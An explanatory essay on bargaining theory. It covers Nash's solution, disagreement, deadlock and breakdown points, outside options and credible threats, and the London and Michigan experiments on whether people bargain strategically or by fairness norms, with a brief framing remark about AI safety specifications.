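# How disagreement payoffs and outside options affect bargaining: the experiments and their bearing on AI safety specifications

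## What bargaining theory says about the payoff from not agreeing

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide a gain they can obtain only by agreeing. When a buyer and a seller haggle over a house, or a union and an employer over a wage, both sides prefer some deal to none but want different deals. Economists long attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability" that theory did little to explain. John Nash's papers of the early 1950s changed that, and economists now have several theories that each identify a single division. In nearly all of them, the division depends heavily on what each party would receive without a deal.

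The payoff from not agreeing is easy to set in a laboratory, and from the 1980s experimenters in London and elsewhere varied it to see how it affected agreements. It also matters to anyone who uses a bargaining formula to combine the preferences of several groups into a safety specification for an AI system, meaning a formal statement of which outcomes of the system's behaviour are acceptable. Someone has to choose the figure the formula uses for what each group gets if the groups fail to agree.

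### The cake and the disagreement point

In the simplest bargaining problem, two parties can share a fixed sum of money M, the cake, if they agree on how to divide it. The possible agreements are the pairs of amounts that add up to M or less. If the parties do not agree, party 1 receives d₁ and party 2 receives d₂. These amounts are their disagreement payoffs, and the pair (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. The disagreement payoffs add up to less than M, and the difference, M − d₁ − d₂, is the surplus. An agreement is individually rational if it gives each party at least its disagreement payoff.

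Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two parties should expect to get from bargaining if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. He set a few conditions, such as that parties in symmetrical positions gain equally, and proved that the only agreement satisfying them all is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without cooperation.

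Nash's own example is a trade without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash assigned each object a number for how much each man values it. Without a deal, both keep what they have. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades everything except the box for everything except the hat, so Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. The answer is simpler if the units are pounds and the two can also pay each other. Bill would then keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. Bill would pay Jack £5, so each would gain £9. Nash's general result for such cases is that both bargainers make the same money profit.

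The same result follows quickly for the cake, if the parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they value an even chance of £10 exactly as much as £5 in hand. Party 1 gets x₁ and party 2 gets M − x₁, so the product to maximise is

(x₁ − d₁) × (M − x₁ − d₂).

The two factors always add up to the surplus, whatever x₁ is, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each party therefore gains half the surplus:

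x₁ = d₁ + (M − d₁ − d₂)/2.

In the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) describes Nash's solution as a generalisation of this equal-gains rule to problems in which the parties' satisfaction does not rise in proportion to the money they receive.

Rearranging the formula gives x₁ = M/2 + d₁/2 − d₂/2. Each extra pound of party 1's disagreement payoff raises its share by 50p, and each extra pound of party 2's lowers it by 50p. The gain is only 50p because an extra pound of d₁ also shrinks the surplus by a pound, half of which party 1 would have received.

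Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, add the sizes of these two effects together. The sum, here 50p plus 50p, is the responsiveness of the agreement to the disagreement payoffs, and its predicted value is 1. The prediction for the sum holds in more cases than the prediction for either effect alone. If party 1 is the stronger bargainer and takes 70 per cent of the surplus, an extra pound of its own disagreement payoff adds only 30p to the amount it receives, and an extra pound of the other party's reduces that amount by 70p, but the total is still a pound. Risk aversion does not lower the sum below 1 in the standard cases either. The sum is exactly 1 if the parties' dislike of a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth (constant absolute risk aversion). It is 1 or more if, instead, either party's dislike of a gamble over a given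 fraction of its wealth is the same at every level (constant relative risk aversion). Unequal bargaining skill and ordinary risk aversion therefore cannot easily explain a measured responsiveness well under 1.

Switching to a different solution does not help either. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived the best-known rival to Nash's rule from a different set of conditions. Their solution sets the parties' gains in proportion to the most each could gain if the other got no more than its disagreement payoff. When risk-neutral parties divide a cake, that maximum is the whole surplus for both of them, so they gain equally and the formula above still applies. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that every well-known solution of this kind gives the same result here. The solutions can differ if either party is not risk-neutral.

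The purpose of the formula is less settled. Crawford remarks that Nash did not make clear whether he meant it to predict agreements or to recommend them. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), treats it as a prediction about rational people and expressly sets aside what a just agreement is and how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

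### Several ways of not agreeing

Nash described the disagreement point as the expectation of "no cooperation between the bargainers" and gave it the value zero. A single value is enough for his example of Bill and Jack, because each keeps his own things if they don't agree. But most disputes can end without agreement in more than one way, and the payoffs may be quite different in each.

During a strike over wages, the workers live on strike pay and the firm sells from its stock. These payoffs make up the deadlock point, which is what the parties get while the dispute is unresolved and all they would ever get if it lasted forever. If the talks end for good without agreement, the workers find other jobs and the firm finds other workers, and what they then receive is the breakdown point. Talks can break down by choice, when one side walks out, or by chance, when something outside the parties'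 control ends them. A party's outside option is what it gets by choosing to leave. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives an example of breakdown by chance, in which two firms are still arguing over how to divide the returns from a new technology when an outsider discovers a better one and leaves them nothing to divide.

Muthoo also uses marriage to show how much the two points can differ. A couple who cannot agree about housework may go on living together in bad temper, or they may divorce. A wife who minds the quarrels much less than her husband does has a good deadlock payoff, which helps her in day-to-day negotiation. Her prospects after a divorce could be much better or much worse than that payoff.

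So the formula needs a d₁ and a d₂, and the situation may offer two or three candidates for each.

### Which payoff belongs in the formula

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, argued that the right disagreement point depends on what drives the parties to settle. They studied two models in which the parties take turns making offers until one accepts. In the first, the parties settle because they would rather have their money now than later. In the second, they don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries a small risk that the talks will break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither party would want to deviate at any stage. As the loss from one more round of bargaining approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution in both models, but the disagreement point is the deadlock point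 in the first and the breakdown point in the second.

The 1989 survey defines the disagreement point in both cases as what the parties would end up with if both refused every offer forever. That outcome is permanent deadlock if nothing interrupts the talks, and eventual breakdown if each round may be the last. When talks can break down, a party with a good breakdown payoff risks less by refusing another offer.

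Both pressures can be present at once. Set the deadlock payoffs at zero, let λ be the rate at which chance ends the talks, and let ρ be the rate at which a party discounts the future. Then, according to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, a party whose breakdown payoff is b should enter the formula with

d = λb/(λ + ρ).

The breakdown payoff counts for almost nothing when λ is much smaller than ρ, and almost in full when λ is much larger. Suppose the cake is £10, the breakdown payoffs are £4 for party 1 and £1 for party 2, and λ equals ρ for both parties. The effective disagreement payoffs are then £2 and £0.50, and party 1 gets £5.75. It would get £5 if only impatience mattered and £6.50 if only the risk of breakdown did.

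Muthoo illustrates a chance breakdown in bargaining with a house sale. Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000, so they have £20,000 to divide. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle at £60,000. The price changes if there is a small chance each day that the housing market picks up and ends their bargaining, leaving Aruna with a £3,000 profit from another buyer and Mohan with a £7,000 gain on another house. Only £10,000 of the gain then depends on their agreeing. Half of that plus her £3,000 gives Aruna £8,000, so the price is £58,000. If the upturn would bring her £8,000 instead of £3,000, the same calculation gives a price of £60,500. Her breakdown payoff has risen by £5,000 and the price by half as much, in line with the 50p rule.

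Labour economists have often not asked what drives the parties to settle. According to the survey, models of wage negotiations commonly ignored timing and set the disagreement point at what each side would get after walking out. Nearly thirty years later, Ken Binmore and Jon Eguia, in their chapter of Schofield and Caballero (2017), *State, Institutions and Democracy*, found this practice still well established in models of how workers and firms find each other and set pay, and called its survival "a wonder".

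The choice affects what such models predict. For example, suppose a worker brings in £600 a week and could earn £200 elsewhere, and both worker and firm get nothing during a dispute. If the outside wage is the disagreement payoff, the formula gives a wage of £400, and a £50 rise in what other employers pay adds £25 to it. If the deadlock point is the disagreement point, the wage is £300, and the same rise doesn't change it.

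Binmore and Eguia accept that the breakdown point is right for the Nash demand game, where both parties name their demands at the same time. Each party receives its demand if the two are compatible. Otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs, with no chance to try again. Binmore and Eguia argue that wage talks are different because an employer who hears a final demand can refuse it and make a counter-offer before the worker has had time to leave.

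### Why a threat to leave for less is not credible

In the model with turn-taking and impatience, then, an outside option only sets a minimum on what a party will accept, and it does not belong in the formula as a disagreement payoff. *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Sutton, 1986) uses the outside option as its main illustration of what these step-by-step models add to Nash's approach.

The argument depends on whether a threat to leave is credible. In the £10 cake example, suppose party 1 can leave at any time and collect £4, and party 2 has offered £5. Party 1 threatens to leave unless it gets £6.50. If party 2 refuses, leaving would cost party 1 a pound, so it will carry on with the talks instead. Party 2 knows this and can ignore the threat, so the £4 has no effect on the bargain.

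If party 1 can get £6 elsewhere, it really would leave rather than accept £5, so party 2 has to improve the offer. But party 2 only has to offer £6 (or a penny more), because party 1 then no longer gains by leaving. Party 1 cannot use the £6 to push for £7.50, for the same reason that it could not use the £4. If both parties could get more outside than the bargain would give them, they would not reach an agreement.

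Muthoo applies this to the house sale by supposing that another buyer has made Aruna a fixed offer. If the offer is £59,000, Mohan still pays £60,000, as he would have without it. If the formula had treated the £59,000 as her disagreement payoff, he would have paid £64,500. If the offer is above £60,000, he has to match it but does not have to exceed it. So a £9,000 profit that Aruna can take whenever she likes does not affect the price, whereas in the housing-market example a smaller profit that chance may force on her does. When chance ends the talks, nobody has to carry out a threat against their own interest, so credibility is not an issue.

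Another of Muthoo's examples involves a thief, Jake, who has stolen a million dollars, and a corrupt policeman who has caught him. If the policeman reports him, Jake loses the money and pays a penalty, and the policeman gets no bribe. By the credibility argument, the bribe is half a million dollars however severe the penalty, because the policeman would always rather take the bribe than report Jake and get nothing. If one instead treats being reported as the disagreement point, the bribe rises with the penalty, reaching $800,000 for a penalty that Jake would pay $600,000 to avoid. Many readers will find it odd that, under the credibility argument, a man facing a long prison sentence should pay no more than one facing a small fine, but Muthoo anticipates this reaction and stands by the logic.

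The argument depends on details of how people negotiate. In the standard model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that Avner Shaked, one of the economists behind the London experiments, instead let a party leave straight after the other side refused its offer, as a trader on the telephone might. A party can then present an offer as final. The other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the prediction is no longer unique. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also call it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options using a somewhat different model.

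A party may also be able to make an empty threat credible. Muthoo cites Thomas Schelling's example of union officials who stir up their members so much before the talks that the officials could not accept a low wage even if they wanted to. Such a threat works because backing down would hurt the party that made it, and the harm has to be large.

### Three rival predictions

Experimenters have mostly compared three simple rules for dividing the cake. Under split-the-difference, each party gets its breakdown payoff plus half the surplus, which is the Nash solution with the breakdown point as the disagreement point. Under deal-me-out, the parties split the cake equally unless one party's outside option is worth more than half, in which case that party gets a share equal to that option's value and the other gets the rest. The credibility argument implies this rule for equally patient parties who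 get nothing while they argue. Under the equal split, each party gets half the cake whatever the disagreement payoffs are. No strategic argument supports this rule in unequal situations, but Anbarci and Feltovich, reviewing earlier experiments, write that the 50–50 norm exerts "a powerful pull" on outcomes.

For a cake of £10 the rules give the following shares, with party 1's share first.

| Rule | Payoffs of £4 and £1 without a deal | Payoffs of £6 and £1 without a deal |
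|---|---|---|
| Split-the-difference | £6.50 / £3.50 | £7.50 / £2.50 |
| Deal-me-out | £5 / £5 | £6 / £4 |
| Equal split | £5 / £5 | £5 / £5 |

With outside options of £4 and £1, deal-me-out and the equal split both predict £5 each. An experimenter who sees people settle there cannot tell whether they recognised that a threat to leave was empty or split the money equally without considering threats. To separate the two rules, one party's outside option must be worth more than half the cake. Anbarci and Feltovich call this dominant bargaining power. Under an equal split, party 1 would then be giving up £6 to receive £5.

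The rules also differ in how much party 1's share rises when its payoff from not agreeing rises by £1. Under split-the-difference, the share rises by 50p in both columns, and under the equal split it doesn't change. Under deal-me-out, it doesn't change when the payoff is £4 but rises by the full £1 when the payoff is £6.

Which of the three answers is theoretically correct depends on how the talks can end. Where bargainers take turns and may leave when they choose, strategic theory gives deal-me-out, so it predicts that a £4 option will not change the outcome. In a Nash demand game with the same £4 and £1, incompatible demands end the bargaining immediately. Theory usually predicts split-the-difference there, so a settlement of £5 each would contradict it.

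## The 1989 London experiment: an outside option of nothing, £2 or £4

In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) changed only the value of the outside option to test whether students at the London School of Economics would ignore an empty threat to leave. Binmore and his colleagues complained that economists had often "naively" entered outside options in the Nash formula as disagreement payoffs, and they compared that method's predictions with those of a model in which the parties take turns. They had circulated a working paper of the same title (1985), and Binmore (2007) reprinted the article with a commentary in *Does game theory work?*.

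### The design

In the experiment, 120 students bargained in 60 anonymous pairs, each over a cake of £7. Player 1 proposed a division, which player 2 could accept or refuse. After a refusal, player 2 made a counterproposal, and they took turns this way until someone accepted. Every refusal cut all the sums in the game by 10 per cent, so the cake was worth £6.30 at the second proposal and £5.67 at the third.

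Only player 2 could opt out, which ended the game and left player 1 with nothing. Player 2 got nothing for opting out in 10 pairs, £2 in 25 pairs and £4 in another 25 pairs. These amounts shrank along with the cake.

The only pressure to settle in this game is the cost of waiting, because the talks never break down at random. In strategic theory, the disagreement point in the Nash formula is therefore the deadlock point, which is zero for both players here, rather than player 2's outside option.

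### Why player 2 should get slightly less than half

The students played a version of the alternating-offers game, the standard model of haggling. According to the survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, Ingolf Ståhl was the first to study it, mostly in versions with a last round, where one can reason backwards from the end. Ariel Rubinstein solved the version without a last round in 1982.

Almost any division in such a game looks stable if players can bind themselves in advance. For example, if player 1 could commit to holding out for 80 per cent, player 2 could do no better than settle for 20. Rubinstein therefore counted only strategies that each player would still want to follow at every later point of the game, whatever had happened before.

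Take the cake as 1, and let δ be the fraction of its value that money keeps after a refusal, here 0.9. (The survey's term for δ is the discount factor.) Suppose first that there is no outside option and that whoever makes the proposal ends up keeping a share x. The other player could refuse and become the proposer, but of a cake that has shrunk to δ, and would then keep δx. The proposer has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so

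1 − x = δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

Player 1, the proposer, gets 1/(1 + δ) and player 2 gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, these shares are 0.526 and 0.474, or £3.68 and £3.32 of the £7. Player 1 does a little better only because the cake shrinks by a tenth before player 2 can make an offer. If refusals barely shrank the cake, both shares would be close to a half.

This calculation finds one equilibrium, but there might be others in which the players behave less regularly. Shaked and Sutton (1984), in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, found a short way to rule them out while studying a firm that can, with some friction, replace the worker it is bargaining with. They set an upper and a lower limit on player 1's share, then show that the two limits are equal.

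Player 1 can never get more than the whole cake, so the first upper limit on player 1's share is 1. When player 2 proposes, player 1 can therefore get at most 0.9 by refusing, and player 2 is sure of at least 0.1. One step earlier, when player 1 proposes, player 2 is sure of at least 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 by refusing, so player 1 can get at most 0.91. Repeating the argument from 0.91 lowers the limit to 0.837, then to 0.778, and so on.

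The lower limit on player 1's share, by contrast, rises. It starts at zero, so player 2 can get at most the whole cake when proposing. That is worth 0.9 one round earlier, so player 2 would accept any offer above 0.9, which guarantees player 1 about 0.1. Repeating the argument raises the limit to 0.181 and then 0.247. Each repetition replaces a limit y, upper or lower, with 1 − δ + δ²y, and both sequences approach 1/(1 + δ). Only one equilibrium share is therefore possible, and the players should settle on the first offer.

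The prediction is precise, but it depends on features of the game that can look incidental. In one version the survey describes, each player loses a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage, and player 1 takes the entire cake if player 1's cost is even slightly lower than player 2's. If a dollar divides only into whole cents and a refusal costs less than 1 per cent, any division can be an equilibrium. That problem did not arise in London, where the students lost 70p by the first refusal. The result also fails for more than two bargainers. In an example of Shaked's, three players take turns proposing, and any division among them can be an equilibrium as long as a refusal destroys no more than half the cake.

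### Adding the outside option

If player 2 can now leave after refusing an offer and collect a share e of the cake, player 1 has to match either leaving or making a counterproposal, whichever is worth more to player 2.

If e is below δ/(1 + δ), making a counterproposal is always better than leaving, so the earlier argument holds as if the outside option did not exist. With a £7 cake the threshold is £3.32, and the outside options of nothing and £2 are both below it.

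The £4 option is above the threshold. Player 1 has to offer at least £4, since player 2 would otherwise leave. An offer of £4 is also enough. Suppose player 2 refuses it and makes a counterproposal, with the cake now at £6.30. If player 1 refuses that, the cake falls to £5.67 and player 2's option to £3.24, so player 1 can offer £3.24 and keep £2.43. Player 1 will therefore reject any counterproposal that gives them less than £2.43, which leaves player 2 with at most £3.87, 13p less than the £4 they refused.

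The same steps work for any values of e and δ. When player 1 proposes and the option is above the threshold, player 1 keeps 1 − e. A refusal and a counterproposal would give player 2

δ × [1 − δ(1 − e)],

and a little algebra shows that this is less than e exactly when e is greater than δ/(1 + δ). The limits on player 1's share still meet. The upper one is now 1 − e from the outset, because player 2 never accepts less than e, and the lower one rises as before until it reaches the same figure. Player 2 therefore gets e or δ/(1 + δ), whichever is larger. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein credit this result to the experimenters themselves.

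The two theories give player 2 the following shares of the £7.

| Player 2's outside option | Deal-me-out | Split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 (£3.32) | 0.50 (£3.50) |
| £2 | 0.47 (£3.32) | 0.64 (£4.50) |
| £4 | 0.57 (£4.00) | 0.79 (£5.50) |

Deal-me-out is 0.47 here instead of exactly half because player 1 moves first and waiting is costly. The two theories' predictions differ by £1.18 when the option is £2 and by £1.50 when it is £4, which is enough for 25 pairs to show which theory is closer to the results. Deal-me-out and an equal split differ by much less, 18p in the first two rows and 50p in the third.

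The predictions in the deal-me-out column also require the option to shrink at the same rate as the cake. Suppose player 2 could collect an undiminished £2 at any time. After twelve refusals the cake would be worth £1.98, and player 2 would certainly leave. Player 1 would therefore gain nothing by refusing the twelfth proposal, so player 2 could use it to take the whole remaining £2.20. Working back to the first proposal gives player 2 £4.36, which is close to split-the-difference. Delay would shrink the cake but not player 2's £2, so a small option would be valuable even if player 2 never intended to use it early on. The London design's shrinking option is more like a job offer that a worker can take up whenever the talks end, losing a week's outside pay for each week of talking.

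### The results

With the £2 option, 11 of the 25 games ended with player 2 getting 50 or 51 per cent of the cake. That is about 3 percentage points above the deal-me-out prediction and at least 13 below the split-the-difference prediction. The results varied, but they clustered clearly at half the cake, where the £2 gave player 2 no visible advantage.

Strategic theory predicts this result, because a threat to leave for £2 is not credible in this game. The result is therefore not a sign that people fail to use their bargaining position. The Nash formula implies a responsiveness of 1 only when the varied payoff is the correct disagreement payoff, and here it is not.

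The £4 option did make a difference. Four of the 25 outcomes gave player 2 well under 57 per cent, which neither theory can explain. In 18 of the other 21, player 2 got less than about 68 per cent, which is closer to deal-me-out than to split-the-difference. If each of the 21 had been equally likely to fall on either side of that line, at least 18 would fall on the deal-me-out side less than once in a thousand experiments. Binmore and colleagues concluded that the strategic prediction "performs well in comparison with the conventional predictor". The counts support this modest claim about which of the two theories is closer to the results.

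The theory was less accurate about how the students reached these outcomes. It predicts that every pair will agree on the first proposal, but some pairs let the cake shrink before settling, and in some games player 2 opted out. Opting out for £4 is a sensible reply to an offer of £3.50, so the mistake in such a game would be player 1's, and the remaining £3 of the cake goes to nobody. Opt-outs also complicate any count of outcomes by player 2's share. A player 2 who opts out at once with £4 gets the 57 per cent that deal-me-out predicts, but deal-me-out also predicts an agreement that gives player 1 £3.

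Other delays are harder to explain as good play. In experiments with shrinking cakes, including this one, some subjects make counterproposals that are worse for themselves than the offer they have just refused. For example, a player might turn down £3.20 of the £7 and then ask for half of the remaining £6.30, which is £3.15. People who care about their proportion of the cake, or about not giving in, may do this without miscalculating. Delay may also come from players learning about each other. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that some simple versions of the theory don't allow for such learning. In these versions, if a player is supposed to propose an equal split but has always demanded 60 per cent, the opponent must still expect an equal split next time.

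Some of the refused counterproposals were near split-the-difference. Some bargainers evidently did think of a division along those lines and had it turned down, which a list of final agreements would not show. In the £4 game, a player 2 who asks for 79 per cent at the second proposal wants £4.95 of the £6.30 and leaves player 1 with £1.35. By the calculation above, player 1 can expect £2.43 from refusing, so refusal is the right reply. But a player 1 who simply found 21 per cent insulting would also refuse, so an observer cannot tell the reason from the refusal alone.

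### Strategy or fairness

The same ambiguity affects the main result. With the £2 option, the strategic outcome is only 18p away from an equal split, the obvious fair outcome. Binmore and colleagues admitted this difficulty. The observed cluster, at 50 or 51 per cent, is if anything closer to the equal split than to the strategic outcome of 47 per cent. The £2 games are therefore good evidence against split-the-difference but weak evidence that anyone reasoned about credible threats.

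Fairness alone does not explain the results, though, because more than one division can claim to be fair. Player 2 might say that the £2 is already theirs and only the other £5 should be shared. Each side would then gain £2.50 and player 2 would end with £4.50, which is split-the-difference. A fairness explanation must therefore also assume that the students saw the whole £7 as the amount to be shared. They may not have been thinking about fairness at all. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, mention two possible reasons why equal splits attract people. One is that people prefer fair outcomes. The other is that half is a focal point, a division that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to settle on it.

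The £4 games are a better test, since half the cake is £3.50 and player 2 can get more than that by leaving. A rule of always splitting equally fails in most of them. But the results don't rule out a slightly more flexible rule, which is to start from half and concede only as much as it takes to stop the other side from leaving. That rule gives player 2 £4, the same as the strategic prediction, and requires no thought about the third or fourth proposal. Players only have to notice that nobody with £4 available will take £3.50.

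The experiment gives good reason to prefer deal-me-out to split-the-difference as a forecast for this kind of bargaining, but much less reason to think that people follow the reasoning in the proof. How they reason hardly matters for forecasts under the same conditions, but it does matter if the conditions change. If an outside event can end the talks, someone who splits the money equally unless the other side would leave will keep doing so, while a strategic bargainer will start to take a £2 breakdown payoff into account.

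Another way to separate the explanations is to change who can leave and when, which alters the strategic prediction without making an equal split any less fair. Sloof (2005) did this in a later experiment, reported in *Opting Out*. In one version, which Sloof calls a bazaar, only the responder, the player answering an offer, could opt out, as in London. In the other, a "high-tech market", the proposer could also opt out after a refusal. This weakens the responder, who can no longer count on having a turn to make a counterproposal, so the threat to delay agreement is effectively empty. Theory therefore predicts that the first proposer gets significantly more in the high-tech market. The results agreed with the theory once Sloof allowed for some players being averse to inequality. This suggests that the rules for leaving influence what people settle for, and that a model of bargainers who care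 only about their own money is incomplete.

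## The 1991 London experiment: walking out by choice or being cut off by chance

Two years after the first London experiment appeared, the same team and Peter Morgan published *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991). It compared games that broke down only if a player chose to end them with games that chance could end after any refusal. Strategic theory treats these very differently, because a breakdown payoff belongs in the Nash formula only if chance may impose it. Someone who divides money by a fixed standard of fairness has much less reason to care about the difference, because the cake and the breakdown payoffs are the same in both games.

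### The design

The players took turns making offers over a cake of £5. In the chosen version, the talks broke down only if a player ended them. In the forced version, every refusal carried a 10 per cent chance of breakdown. In both versions, a breakdown left player 1 with 4 per cent of the cake (20p) and player 2 with either 36 per cent (£1.80) or 64 per cent (£3.20), depending on the game. The experimenters collected 120 games in each of the four conditions.

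The 1989 students had bargained only once. This time the students were in groups of four and played six practice games followed by four for money, changing partners and roles as they went, so they could learn from experience and see the game from both sides. But each player had only three possible opponents, and over ten games must have met one of them at least four times. A habit that developed in one group could affect many of its games, so the 120 games are weaker evidence than games between 120 separate pairs would be.

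The economist Peter Cramton repeated the experiment at Yale.

### Why forced breakdown leads to split-the-difference

The predictions for the version where walking out is a choice follow from the 1989 argument. If a refusal costs a tenth of what is at stake, a payoff of 36 per cent is too small to matter, so player 2 gets 47 per cent of the cake, or £2.37. A payoff of 64 per cent exceeds that share, so player 1 has to match it by offering £3.20.

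In the forced version, nobody has to decide to leave. Let b₁ and b₂ be the two breakdown payoffs as shares of the cake. Suppose that player 1 always offers player 2 a share y, and that player 2, when proposing, always offers player 1 a share z. If player 2 refuses y, there is a 90 per cent chance that the game continues and player 2 can keep 1 − z, and a 10 per cent chance that player 2 is left with b₂. Player 1 has to offer as much as this gamble is worth and has no reason to offer more. The same is true of player 2's offers, so

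y = 0.9 × (1 − z) + 0.1 × b₂

z = 0.9 × (1 − y) + 0.1 × b₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first and rearranging gives

y = b₂ + 0.474 × (1 − b₁ − b₂).

The 0.474 is 0.9/1.9, the fraction of the whole cake that player 2 gets in the alternating-offers game without an outside option. Here player 2 gets that fraction of only the surplus, plus their breakdown payoff. With breakdown payoffs of £1.80 for player 2 and 20p for player 1, the surplus is £3, so player 2 gets £1.80 plus £1.42, or £3.22. With £3.20 and 20p, the surplus is £1.60, so player 2 gets £3.20 plus 76p, or £3.96.

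Split-the-difference would give player 2 half the surplus, for totals of £3.30 and £4. Player 2 gets slightly less in equilibrium because player 1 proposes first, but this advantage disappears as the chance of breakdown after each refusal approaches zero. Shaked and Sutton's method of bounding the equilibrium payoffs from above and below works here too, and it shows that there is no other equilibrium.

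Suppose player 1 offers an equal split of £2.50 when player 2's breakdown payoff is £1.80. If player 2 refuses and the game continues, player 2 can offer player 1 £1.62 and keep £3.38. Player 1 should accept, because refusing gives a 90% chance of £1.78 and a 10% chance of 20p, which is also worth £1.62 on average. Refusing the equal split therefore gives player 2 a 90% chance of £3.38 and a 10% chance of £1.80. That is worth £3.22 on average, so a risk-neutral player 2 should refuse the £2.50.

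In this example, player 2 doesn't need to threaten to leave. Refusing an offer is enough to create a risk that bargaining will be cut off, and player 1 would lose more if that happened.

The table gives player 2's predicted share in each condition.

| Player 2's breakdown payoff | Breakdown by choice | Breakdown by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (£1.80) | 0.47 (£2.37) | 0.64 (£3.22) |
| 0.64 (£3.20) | 0.64 (£3.20) | 0.79 (£3.96) |

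Comparing the two rows does little to test the theory of credible threats. Raising the breakdown payoff increases player 2's predicted share by 83p in the chosen version and 74p in the forced one, a difference an experimenter could hardly detect. Comparing the columns is much more useful, because replacing choice with chance should raise player 2's share by 85p when the breakdown payoff is low and 76p when it is high.

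The columns also separate strategic bargaining from the simple rule that could explain the 1989 results, which was to start from half the cake and concede only enough to stop the other side from leaving. Someone following that rule would settle for the same division whether breakdown came by choice or by chance. Player 2 would get £2.50 in both games with the low payoff and £3.20 in both with the high payoff, since even in the forced version player 2 can be sure of £3.20 by refusing every offer until chance ends the game.

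The low-payoff game with forced breakdown is the hardest test for the strategic theory. An equal split gives both players more than a breakdown would, so neither has an obvious reason to object. For the theory's prediction to hold, player 2 has to see that a small risk of breakdown, which threatens both players, justifies demanding 72p more than an equal split.

### What the players called fair

*Gaming with Fairness*, by Zwick and Mak, reviews the long dispute over whether strategy or fairness governs games of this kind and describes the position that Binmore and his co-authors reached through their experiments. On this view, people who meet an unfamiliar bargaining problem choose equal division because it is an obvious compromise that the other side will accept. They abandon it once they understand where the advantage lies, which takes practice and enough money at stake to make the details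 worth attending to. The 1991 article describes equal division as a rule of thumb that other rules can displace if it is not too firmly established. Its authors therefore did not claim that people are natural strategists or that fairness has no influence.

They also asked the players what they thought was fair. The answers moved towards what each player's own game had produced.

This is some evidence against the view that a fixed idea of fairness drives the bargaining. If students had brought such an idea with them, it should not have depended on whether the talks in their game ended by chance or by choice. Binmore and colleagues took the answers as a sign that players justify their new behaviour by calling it fair.

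The answers could have other explanations. A player who has just taken £3.20 of a £5 cake has a motive to call that fair and loses nothing by saying so. Within a game, causation could also run the other way, if players who already thought an unequal division fair were more willing to propose or accept one. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to deliberately give people different experiences and see whether their ideas of fairness changed accordingly.

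### Teaching a norm and watching it erode

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, came close to doing this at the University of Michigan. They had 252 students play a Nash demand game 50 times each, in groups of 12, switching opponents and roles. The first 10 games were practice against computer players programmed to move gradually towards one of four divisions, and the other 40 were against people.

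The players bargained over lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of $10, and received none if their demands were incompatible. Player 1 could get at most 10 tickets and player 2 at most 5, so that well-known bargaining solutions would give different answers.

| Division taught in practice | Player 1's tickets | Player 2's tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.8 | 3.4 |
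| Nash solution | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| Largest total (utilitarian) | 9.9 | 2.1 |

In an ordinary demand game all four divisions are equilibria, because a player who asks for more gets nothing and a player who asks for less gives tickets away. The experimenters therefore gave two demands some chance of success even if they slightly exceeded the limit on what the players could claim. That chance fell as the excess grew. Nash had used the same device, which leaves only equilibria close to his solution. Because the computer accepted demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, the Michigan game had 12 sensible equilibria, ranging from 6.3 and 3.6 tickets to 9.3 and 2.5. The equal-gains and largest-total divisions lie outside this range.

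When the students began playing against people, their demands were near the division they had been taught in the practice games, although the division with the largest total was hard to establish. Groups that had learned equal gains or the largest total then drifted away from it, while groups that had learned the Nash solution stayed there. By the last two games, a player facing the typical opposing demand could gain no more than about a twentieth of a ticket, or half a cent, by departing from the typical demand. In most groups, an on-screen indicator helped players find their best demand, but groups without it behaved in much the same way.

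The drift away from equal gains is weaker evidence against a fairness motive than it seems. Every student played both roles, so a division that favoured player 1 favoured everyone about half the time. A student averages 4.1 tickets a game under equal gains and 5.65 under the Nash solution, so people who cared only about ending the session equal would have been glad to move. But this cannot explain why groups also moved away from the division with the largest total, which gives everyone an average of 6 tickets a game. They drifted to divisions that were worse for them all because each player could gain a little by changing their own demand. Unlike a shared wish for fairness or for the common good, strategic incentives explain both movements.

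After the last game, Binmore and colleagues asked the students what amount would be fair for each player. Across groups, the median answer for player 1 rose almost exactly one for one with the median final demand in that role. Differences in final demands accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in what groups called fair, and for 90 per cent among groups that had the on-screen indicator.

These results are better evidence than the 1991 questionnaire that play shapes people's ideas of fairness, because the experimenters assigned the groups' starting points. Those starting points still had some effect at the end. On average, the groups that had learned equal gains moved only a little over halfway to the Nash solution. The computer players that the groups met in practice therefore probably caused some of their disagreement about what was fair.

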